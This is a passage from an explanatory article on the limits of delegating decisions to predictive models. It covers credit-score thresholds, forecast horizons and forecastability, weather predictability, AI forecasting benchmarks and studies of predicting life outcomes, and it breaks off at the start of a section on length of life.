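# Limits on delegating decisions to predictive models: how far ahead, how widely, and where people should decide

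## From a prediction to a delegated decision

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that estimates an unknown outcome for a new case. The outcome is usually in the future, such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or a defendant will return for trial. Institutions used such rules long before machine learning. The Fair Isaac Corporation introduced the first credit score in 1958, and the size and interest rate of a consumer loan in the United States now depend mostly on a score of this kind, according to *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk scores to inform decisions on release before trial.

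Delegation means giving a model's output authority over a decision. The authority can be slight, as when a loan officer reads a score along with other documents, or complete, as when software sends a refusal that nobody at the bank has seen.

### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. A chain of steps leads from her application to the eventual result. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces much the same chain in lending, hospitals, schools and courts.

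*Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a well-known dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, covers 1,000 German loans and lists 20 facts about each applicant, including the state of their checking account, the purpose of the loan and the time in their present job. A model turns facts like these into a score. Conventional US credit scores rank people by their chance of falling 90 days or more behind on any debt within the next eight quarters. Because these scores only rank people, a bank that wants a probability has to work out the default rate for each score. Suppose that for one applicant it is 15%.

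Next the bank compares the 15% with a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, it classes her as "high risk". It must still choose whether to refuse the loan, charge a higher rate or ask for a guarantor. The last step is the outcome, which the bank sees only if it lends. The records used to train the next model therefore leave out people the bank refused under an earlier rule, because it never learned whether they would have repaid.

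A more accurate score improves one step in this process. Liu and colleagues point out that deployed systems sometimes fail to improve health, schooling or employment even when the model predicts well on its training data.

### Four ways to measure a prediction

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. Suppose four borrowers miss 0, 2, 4 and 6 payments. Guessing the average, 3, for each borrower gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. A model that predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4 has squared errors of 4, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. Its R² is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. R² is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the average and negative for one that predicts worse.

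For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. If two defaulters have scores of 0.6 and 0.3 and three repayers have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible defaulter-repayer pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. Using credit files from a panel of a million US households, Albanesi and Vamossy measured an average AUC of about 0.85 for a widely used credit score and 0.91 for their own machine-learning model.

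AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can hide a serious fault. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy. The division destroys calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 loan applicants with a stated risk of 20% should default. Calibration alone is not enough either. In Albanesi and Vamossy's sample, 18.4% of consumers defaulted, and a model that gave each of them a risk of 18.4% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish one consumer from another.

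Skill is the gain in accuracy over a simple reference forecast. One common version uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), where lower is better. If 20% of borrowers default, a forecast of 20% for everybody has a Brier score of 0.16. A model with a score of 0.12 then has a skill of 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 0.25. R² applies the same idea with the average outcome as the reference. The comparison matters because raw accuracy can make a poor model look good. In the sample mentioned earlier, predicting that nobody would default would be right 81.6% of the time.

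### Where the threshold comes from

The bank's 10% follows from a short calculation about the costs of error. Treat refusal as the action. A needless refusal, of someone who would have repaid, is a false positive and costs C_FP. A loan to someone who defaults is a false negative and costs C_FN. Correct decisions count as zero. For an applicant whose probability of default is p, the average costs are:

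- for refusing: (1 − p) × C_FP
- for lending: p × C_FN

Refusing is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN. The two are equal when C_FP = p × (C_FP + C_FN), which gives the threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 10%. For the applicant at 15%, refusing costs 0.85 on average and lending costs 1.35, so the bank refuses her although she would very probably repay. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general formula and stressed that the best action can be the one that suits the less likely outcome.

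The formula requires a true probability, but a bank has only a score. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the same threshold remains optimal for someone who sees only the score, provided that the score is calibrated. A model trained on the German loans would not be calibrated for a bank's real applicants, because 300 of the 1,000 loans went bad, the result of heavy oversampling of bad credits, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) explains. Suppose that only 5% of real applicants default and that the model gives one of them a risk of 50%. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate lowers that to about 11%. The dataset's suggested costs of 1 and 5 give a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%, so the bank would refuse the loan based on the raw score but grant it based on the corrected one.

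All this applies to decisions that an institution can make one at a time. But a hospital with ten intensive-care beds has a fixed number of places to fill. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that in such cases one patient's place depends on the other patients, so the order of the scores mostly determines who gets a bed.

### Who sets the costs

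The 1 and the 9 express how bad the bank thinks one mistake is compared with the other, and they can't be derived from the loan records. So far the bank has counted only its own losses. Suppose it also counts the harm a needless refusal does to the applicant, and raises the weight of that mistake from 1 to 3. The threshold moves to 3/12, or 0.25, and the woman at 15% gets her loan, although her data, the model and her score haven't changed.

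Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call working out such payoffs "judgment" and treat it as separate from prediction. This separation is an assumption of their economic model, and it can be challenged. Software could infer from a bank's past decisions which costs its officers had in mind. But that would recover an old valuation, perhaps a bad one, and somebody would still have to choose to keep it.

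Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold for a biopsy is therefore a 10% risk, which implies that the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. A patient with young children might reasonably want a lower threshold, and an older man who dreads the procedure might want a higher one. The consequences of an error can also differ from case to case within one institution. In Elkan's card-fraud example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

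Flores and colleagues show that people who judge a model by its accuracy, or share of correct answers, are treating the two kinds of error as equally bad, even if they never say so. This puts the threshold at 0.5. In criminal sentencing, it would mean treating a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release. Even so, when they surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, using a language model to help sort them, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three.

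### How much authority the score has

An institution that has a score and a threshold must still decide how binding the result is. Most arrangements fit one of four degrees of delegation.

| Degree | What happens to the loan | What it takes to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An officer reads the score with the rest of the file and decides | Only the officer's own view, since no result exists before it |
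| Default | The recommendation takes effect unless an officer steps in | An officer with the time and the confidence to object |
| Final decision with appeal | Software approves or refuses, and the applicant may ask for a review | A complaint, and a reviewer with power to reverse |
| Final decision | Software approves or refuses, and nobody reviews the case | A change to the model or to the policy |

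The official description of a system can put it in the wrong category. Raji and colleagues mention a rule that judges who see a risk score must either follow its recommendation or file a reason for departing from it. The judge officially decides, but the recommendation has become the default, because disagreeing takes extra work and leaves a document with the judge's name on it if the released defendant commits a crime.

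Labels have a similar effect. An officer who sees only "high risk" cannot tell whether the predicted risk is 11% or 60%, and nothing prompts them to question how the cut-off weighs false alarms against missed cases. An alert goes further because it determines which cases people look at. When a patient's sepsis score stays below the threshold, no nurse gets a page, and a model meant only to advise may have made the final decision about that patient.

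Having a person handle a case does not guarantee that the person has any discretion. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that people as well as software can apply rules learned from data. An officer ordered to refuse everyone below a certain score has no more discretion than a program. An officer with real authority can listen when an applicant points out a mistake in her credit file, while an automated process may offer her no equivalent chance to be heard. How often staff follow or ignore scores varies a good deal and has to be measured with experiments and field data.

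### Three lengths of time

People who ask how long a prediction is "good for" may have any of three quantities in mind.

The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a prediction and the outcome it concerns. For a conventional US credit score, it is 24 months.

The *period of validity* is how long after training a model still performs well enough to use. It has no fixed relation to the horizon. For decades, lenders who sold mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big US mortgage-finance companies, had to supply scores from a single model, Classic FICO, which its maker, FICO, calls "20-plus year old". The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees both companies, still listed the model as approved on its *Credit Scores* page in October 2026, with no retirement date. This long use doesn't prove that the model remained valid throughout. FHFA considers the newer models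 more predictive, and the AUC of the score that Albanesi and Vamossy tested dropped notably during the crisis of 2007–2009.

A model's training data must be at least as old as its prediction horizon is long, because a two-year outcome takes two years to observe. Albanesi and Vamossy therefore had to predict defaults for the second quarter of 2008 with a model trained on data from the second quarter of 2006, before the crisis.

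The *commitment period* is how long a decision binds an institution before it can be revised at acceptable cost. Loans in SCI2S's *German Credit data set* run from 4 to 72 months, so a 24-month forecast would cover all of the shortest loan but only a third of the longest. If a lender can cut a credit card's limit next month, it has committed itself for only a month, even if it used the same score with the same horizon.

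### Predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *predictive optimization* for the systems most in dispute. It means automated decision-making in which machine learning predicts some future outcome for individuals and an institution uses those predictions to make decisions about them. A system must meet every part of this definition. A benefits program that applies handwritten eligibility rules falls outside it because the program uses no machine learning. A check on whether a card payment is fraudulent also falls outside it, because the check concerns the present.

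Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 candidate applications, and chose eight for close study. One was Upstart, a lending company. Its model is meant to capture creditworthiness but actually predicts repayment or future salary, and the company uses the prediction to decide whether to lend and at what rate. Upstart has claimed that over 75% of its loan decisions are fully automated. The developer of Velogica, a life-insurance tool also among the eight, has claimed that human underwriters handle fewer than 5% of applications. Wang and colleagues consider all such systems illegitimate by default until the developer shows how they avoid a set of recurring flaws. Wang and colleagues base this position on ethics and law as well as accuracy.

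One can reject that presumption and still want to know where delegation should stop. The answer depends partly on how far ahead the model can usefully predict, since a score that separates good borrowers from bad over two years may predict little about the sixth year of a loan. It also depends on how widely one model should decide: for which people and places, over which outcomes and actions, and in how many cases at once. Finally, it depends on where people should decide even when the forecast is sound and the case is ordinary, either because they know something that the data lack or because the person affected has a claim to a human answer.

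## How accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead

A lender who scores an applicant today knows her debts, her job and her payment record. Most of these facts will still hold next month. Over six years she may change jobs, marry, fall ill or inherit a house. Today's file contains few hints of these events, and each one makes it a weaker guide to whether she is still paying. Accuracy can also fall without unexpected outside events. Weather forecasters never measure the present state of the air perfectly, and their small errors grow until the forecast is no more accurate than simply predicting the seasonal average.

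### A ceiling that no model can pass

Researchers can measure how much usable information remains at each forecast distance. They start with logarithmic loss, a way of scoring probabilities. A forecaster who gave probability q to what then happened receives a penalty of −ln q nats. The penalty is about 0.11 nats if the forecaster gave it 90% and 2.30 if they gave it 10%.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who knows only this should say 50% every day, and will have a log loss of 0.69 nats each time. A barometer then splits the days into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of rain and one with a 10% chance. A forecaster who reads it has an average log loss of 0.33 nats. The reduction, about 0.37 nats, is the *mutual information* between the barometer reading and the rain.

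Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, calls this quantity *forecastability* when the outcome lies h steps in the future:

F(h) = H(Y at time t+h) − H(Y at time t+h, given I)

Y is the value to predict, t is the present, and I is the information the forecaster has declared. H is entropy, the lowest average penalty any forecaster could achieve. The first H is calculated without I and the second with it. The idea is older than its name, and Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, credits the result to a 2004 paper on climate prediction by DelSole.

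The ceiling follows from splitting a model's average penalty into the entropy that remains given I and a surplus that depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The surplus cannot be negative, and it is the only part that a larger network or longer training can reduce. When it reaches zero, the model's gain over a forecaster who ignores I is exactly F(h), which is the most any model can gain from the same data.

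New data can raise the ceiling by changing I. A bank that adds a live feed of salary payments to its credit files may learn something about next year's defaults that no analysis of the old files could have revealed. If the bank instead keeps only a three-digit score and deletes the underlying file, the ceiling can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise.

Catt's *informative horizon set* contains every horizon at which F(h) exceeds a threshold ε, the smallest gain worth having. Somebody has to choose ε by considering the expense of building the model and the consequences of errors, because it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

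### When the informative horizon ends

In one example series, each value keeps 0.9 of the previous value's distance from the average and then receives a random, normally distributed shock. After h steps, 0.9^h of the original distance remains on average, so the correlation between the current value and the value h steps later is 0.9^h. The best possible R² is the square of that correlation, 0.9^(2h), and the forecastability is F(h) = −½ ln(1 − R²).

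| Steps ahead | Best possible R² | Forecastability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.065 |
| 11 | 0.098 | 0.052 |
| 12 | 0.080 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

With a threshold of 0.05 nats, the informative horizon ends at step 11. Catt uses an inequality from information theory to convert nats into a limit on changes in probability. At 0.05 nats, knowing the current value moves the probability of any given event from its base rate by an average of at most 16 percentage points. At step 20, the limit is about 6 points.

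The result depends heavily on how much each value resembles the last. If the step-to-step correlation is 0.3, forecastability is 0.047 nats at the very first step, and no horizon passes the threshold. At 0.95 the informative horizon extends to step 22. (Catt's text puts that last series above 0.5 nats out to step 10, but the formula gives 0.22 there.)

Forecastability can fall and then rise again as forecasts reach further ahead. A household's gas bill this January resembles next January's more than it resembles September's. Catt calculates forecastability at each horizon for a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, using only the current value as information. Forecastability is 0.14 nats one month ahead, drops to 0.0004 near month 6 and is still negligible at month 8. It climbs to about half a nat at month 12 and peaks again at month 24.

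An analyst who tested horizons in order and stopped at the first failure would miss any informative horizons that came later. In another of Catt's examples, months 1–4 and 11–13 are informative and months 5–10 are not, so stopping at month 5 would miss three informative horizons. If the analyst then found a leading indicator that correlates with the outcome six to eight months later, months 6–8 would become informative too, without any change in the type of model.

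Institutions rarely have a formula for their data, so they must estimate forecastability from records. Catt considers this practical for a single series with at least 200 observations when the forecaster uses no more than three past values. For data as rich as a credit file, the estimate can take as much work as building the model, and it can go out of date if the economy changes. In a companion study of more than 42,000 series, Catt compared forecastability in the training data with later forecast errors. For five of the six data frequencies, the rank correlations ran from −0.41 to −0.72, so the measure gives a useful warning about where forecasts will fail but leaves much of the variation in errors unexplained.

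### How small errors grow

In the series above, accuracy falls because new shocks keep occurring. A chaotic system can be unpredictable even without shocks, because paths that start from almost identical states move apart under the same fixed rules.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every d days. An initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/d) after t days. It reaches the largest error that the user can tolerate, E, after

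T = d × log₂(E / e)

If a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.5 degrees and its user can tolerate 4 degrees, the error can double three times before it reaches that limit. If it doubles every five days, the forecast is usable for 15 days, and halving the initial error to 0.25 degrees adds five more. If it doubles every day, the same improvement extends the forecast only from three days to four, and adding ten days would require an initial error about a thousand times smaller. This usable period is one version of the predictable time horizon, which *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes as the average time for which predictions stay above a chosen level of accuracy.

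This formula sets no final limit, because good enough instruments could in principle make the starting error small enough to allow any number of doublings. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere does have a final limit, because errors in small features such as gusts grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms, and then spread to the larger scales. Finer measurement removes the error at one scale but leaves errors at a still smaller scale, which grow even faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement adds five days, the next 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on, the total never exceeds ten days.

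People usually put the limit for weather forecasts at two weeks and credit Lorenz with the number. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it instead to a 1966 report by Charney and others, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere and extrapolated from that. Lorenz's 1969 model illustrates the argument well but lacks some of the processes that drive real weather systems, a criticism he later accepted. Newer models that include these processes give somewhat longer limits. In a 2019 study, cutting the initial error of current forecasts tenfold extended useful skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other experiments put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 days in the tropics.

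### A month of weather, predicted in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit on weather forecasts using GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2015. They asked whether any starting state would have let the model forecast the weather of 2020 accurately more than two weeks ahead.

To find one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how much each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted those numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. They repeated this up to 100 times for a two-day forecast, then lengthened the forecast by three days and continued.

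Over 732 starting times, the adjusted states reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days for 61 of these starting times. They judged these forecasts by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal pressure patterns. It stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant for 33.

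The procedure needs the very weather it is supposed to predict, so no forecaster could have used it on the day. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and leave that problem to future research. Real-time use looks difficult, because the corrections seem to vary too much from day to day for forecasters to learn them from past cases and apply them to new ones. In the study, adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2% over 30 days. The corrections for temperature and wind also lose most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two, so yesterday's would help little today.

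It is unclear whether the experiment disproves the two-week limit, even in principle. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors and formed a physically sensible pattern, a stronger circulation in the tropics. This suggests that they partly correct real errors in the starting state. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap. The rest probably comes from adjustments that offset GraphCast's own faults rather than errors in the starting state.

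Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, report that models trained on reconstructed weather can have a muted butterfly effect, in which small differences at the start fail to spread as they would in the real atmosphere. GraphCast is chaotic, with errors that double in about a day, but it lacks the very fast small-scale error growth on which Lorenz's argument depends, and its one-degree grid is too coarse for thunderstorms. The missing growth may be a defect that makes GraphCast easier to predict than the weather. Vonich and Hakim prefer to see it as a hint that small scales matter less than Lorenz thought, since their forecasts matched real weather for a month. But they had fitted those forecasts to the same month, so the match can't show which interpretation is right.

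Forecasts made without hindsight have also improved. Beucler and colleagues report that AI weather models now rival physics-based ones up to about a month ahead when researchers score them on probabilities. At that range, a forecast can only indicate that some outcomes are more likely than normal, such as a warmer week than usual.

Climate projections reach decades further than weather forecasts, but they estimate how the statistics of weather would change with, for example, more greenhouse gas, not the weather on a given day. Today's temperature map adds almost nothing to such an estimate. Beucler and colleagues add that climate projection is especially difficult for AI models because the conditions they would have to predict are mostly absent from the historical record.

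### AI forecasts of world events

No known equations predict elections, wars or interest rates, so researchers measure the limits of prediction by scoring forecasters. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench compares their forecasts with those of AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about data series such as share prices, while market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

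In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the answers of several models. It ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no identified system had done before.

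"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test did not detect a difference in accuracy. FRI tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which is too high to reject it. A test can give that result even when accuracy differs, if there are too few data to reveal the difference. FRI acknowledges that the margins of error overlap substantially. It also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical link between their questions and the newer ones grows less reliable with time.

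Other measurements are less favorable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which prompted FRI's post, extrapolates from results on the forecasting site Metaculus to estimate that the best AI systems score about 31 points, compared with 36 for the top professionals.

*Not So Fast* is a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the argument. It objects that the humans made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to revise them, although superforecasters normally work in teams and update often. It also objects to the choice of questions. For example, forecasters can use ordinary sports statistics on a market question about whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

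Good Judgment's third complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and in an earlier test the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only did as well as the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence of better judgement, because a correct forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064.

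*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the copying problem with 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. On ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeated the market price it had seen would score 70.9. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market.

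The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, both above the copier line. Dominus argues that these two should be tested without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand, and on that test both beat the market price. The argument is weaker for Cassi's system, since FRI had singled it out for its rank on the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' score rests on only 57 resolved market questions. They had also seen the market price, so neither result measures judgement formed independently of it.

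A newer paper, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without showing them market prices. The models answered 287 questions as they stood on July 1, 2026, and could search only material published before that date. The best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and on roughly a quarter of the questions the models did worse on average than that forecast. On the 54 questions that also had a market price, the leading models did about as well as the market.

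The same experiment illustrates the difference between a better model and better information. Searching improved the scores of all eight models. How much a model gained was closely related to the number of pages it read (a rank correlation of 0.83) but only weakly related to its accuracy without search (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without search, read less than one page per question when it could search and gained little. Eight models are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits Catt's account. Reading more couldn't help when a question depended on evidence that nobody had yet published, or when all the published forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

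None of these comparisons shows how AI accuracy changes as forecasts reach further ahead. Neither FRI's post nor Good Judgment nor Dominus breaks the results down by horizon. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so by July 2026 only those reaching two years ahead or less could have been scored. Wang, Wang and Deng's July 2026 questions had all resolved by October. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted that the resolved questions leaned towards short horizons and plentiful data, and that the longer-range ones were still pending. The claim of parity is therefore no reason for an institution to trust an AI forecast five years ahead.

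### Experts looking 25 years ahead

Evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce because it takes long to collect. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results. Meanwhile, writers on both sides of the debate over whether such forecasts are reliable tend to cite the famous successes or failures that suit them.

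In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), after the last of them came due in 2022. The researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

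On nuclear weapons, specialists lost almost no accuracy as their forecasts reached further ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, that the specialists' AUC was 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy dropped from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no advantage.

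The follow-up discusses the political scientist Treisman's explanation, which is based on how regular the causes are. To build a bomb, a country needs certain technology and a strong motive, and specialists can check for both. Borders change for many different reasons, so knowing about secession in one country may not help much in another. On this view, how many years ahead a forecast reaches matters less than whether today's causes will still operate at the end of that period.

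A forecaster who understands a danger correctly can also give a bad long-range probability by combining the yearly risks wrongly. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% yearly risk becomes 4.9% over five years, 22% over 25 and 63% over a century. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100% over a century, and averaging them would give 1%.

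The nuclear result needs some caution, because an AUC measures only whether forecasters ranked the countries correctly, and they had to predict only whether something would happen within 25 years, not in which year. Just three of the 23 places in the 25-year nuclear forecasts later became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and many of the others were easy to rule out. Tetlock and colleagues also list as limitations small samples, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think.

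Specialists gave Iran, the hard case, an average probability of 52% of becoming a declared nuclear power, and generalists gave it 46%. By 2022 it had not become one. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that an Iranian bomb alone would not have erased the specialists' advantage, but that the advantage would have vanished quickly if several neighbors had built bombs in response.

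## How well people's lives can be predicted years ahead

Tetlock's forecasters judged a few dozen countries on questions he had picked because the answers change slowly. Schools, welfare offices and lenders have to judge individual people, and a death or job loss can change a person's life within a day. Social scientists have tested predictions about individuals using some of the richest data available, and have mostly found them weak over periods of three to six years.

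### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test used a survey that has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to predict the age-15 data before they were released. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and the age-15 outcomes for half the families. They had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades and grit, the household's eviction and material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined a training program.

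None of the 160 teams predicted any of the six outcomes accurately. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organizers ran a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself, or a close proxy, at age 9. The winning entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression, and many entries were less accurate.

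The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams also predicted poorly for the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as a child with very high grades or a household that had lost its home. The errors are therefore hard to attribute to any one team's method.

The task was in one way easier than real forecasting, because the teams could learn from children of the same age whose outcomes at 15 they already knew.

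### Nearly 500 outcomes from the same survey

Six outcomes are a small sample, and others might be easier to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the survey's data up to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the child ate breakfast. The researchers combined two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting variables and 17 kinds of model, and tried many settings of each, which gave up to 15,160 models per outcome. They chose the best procedure on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a procedure that did well by chance would not inflate the results.

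The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, which they defined as the model's R² minus the R² of a regression on one automatically chosen variable. The median skill was 0.01, and it was only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² with one variable |
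|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Child has an asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Machine learning predicted height better than the simple regression did, but that regression used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, the two-variable regression matched the full procedure's 0.62.

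Outcomes about parents alone had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the child alone. The difference persisted for questions that were new at age 15, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by earlier surveys having asked parents many of the same questions. Adults may lead more settled lives than teenagers, but the study can't separate that explanation from others. Composite measures were somewhat easier to predict than single answers (0.06 against 0.02), presumably because random quirks in the answers partly cancel out.

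The study is a preprint, and its results come from half of the families. Cantrell and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis on the other half after peer review. They used one survey and standard methods, and a specialist working on a single outcome might do better. However, for the five outcomes also used in the Challenge, their automated procedure performed about as well as the winning teams.

It's harder to say what the results imply for the models agencies use. Cantrell and colleagues note that models in US social services often predict only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier than predicting six years ahead. Agencies may also have records on far more people, though usually with less detail about each. But an agency's model has to make predictions about a later period than its training data covers, and old patterns may no longer hold by then.

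### Births in the Netherlands

A few thousand families may be too few to learn from. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with far more data. The study asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023, using information up to 2020. They first used a survey in which 1,382 people had known outcomes. A smaller group then used government registers covering the whole target population, about six million people.

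Sivak and colleagues scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted parents who had a child with the share of actual parents the model identified.

| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted parents who had a child | 91% | 55% |
| Actual parents the model found | 66% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Part of the survey model's lead comes from the higher share of new parents in its sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues removed that advantage, the survey model still scored 0.63. It also had smaller errors when they tested both models on the same people.

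The survey's main strength was that it asked whether and when people intended to have a child, which no government register records. A regression on those stated intentions alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. As Catt's account of forecastability would suggest, this new kind of information helped more than adding more people to the same data would have. The register model had four million training cases but improved only marginally after about 100,000.

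Sivak and colleagues then estimated how much of the remaining error was due to luck. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Chance determined how many months conception took, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model given perfect information on age, partnership and intentions reached an F1 of 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births and 0.86 if it caused 17%. Biological luck therefore explains some, but not all, of the survey model's shortfall. The true ceiling may be lower, because the simulation leaves out luck in meeting a partner or keeping a job. It could also be higher if better medical measurements made some of this apparent luck predictable.

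### Length of life

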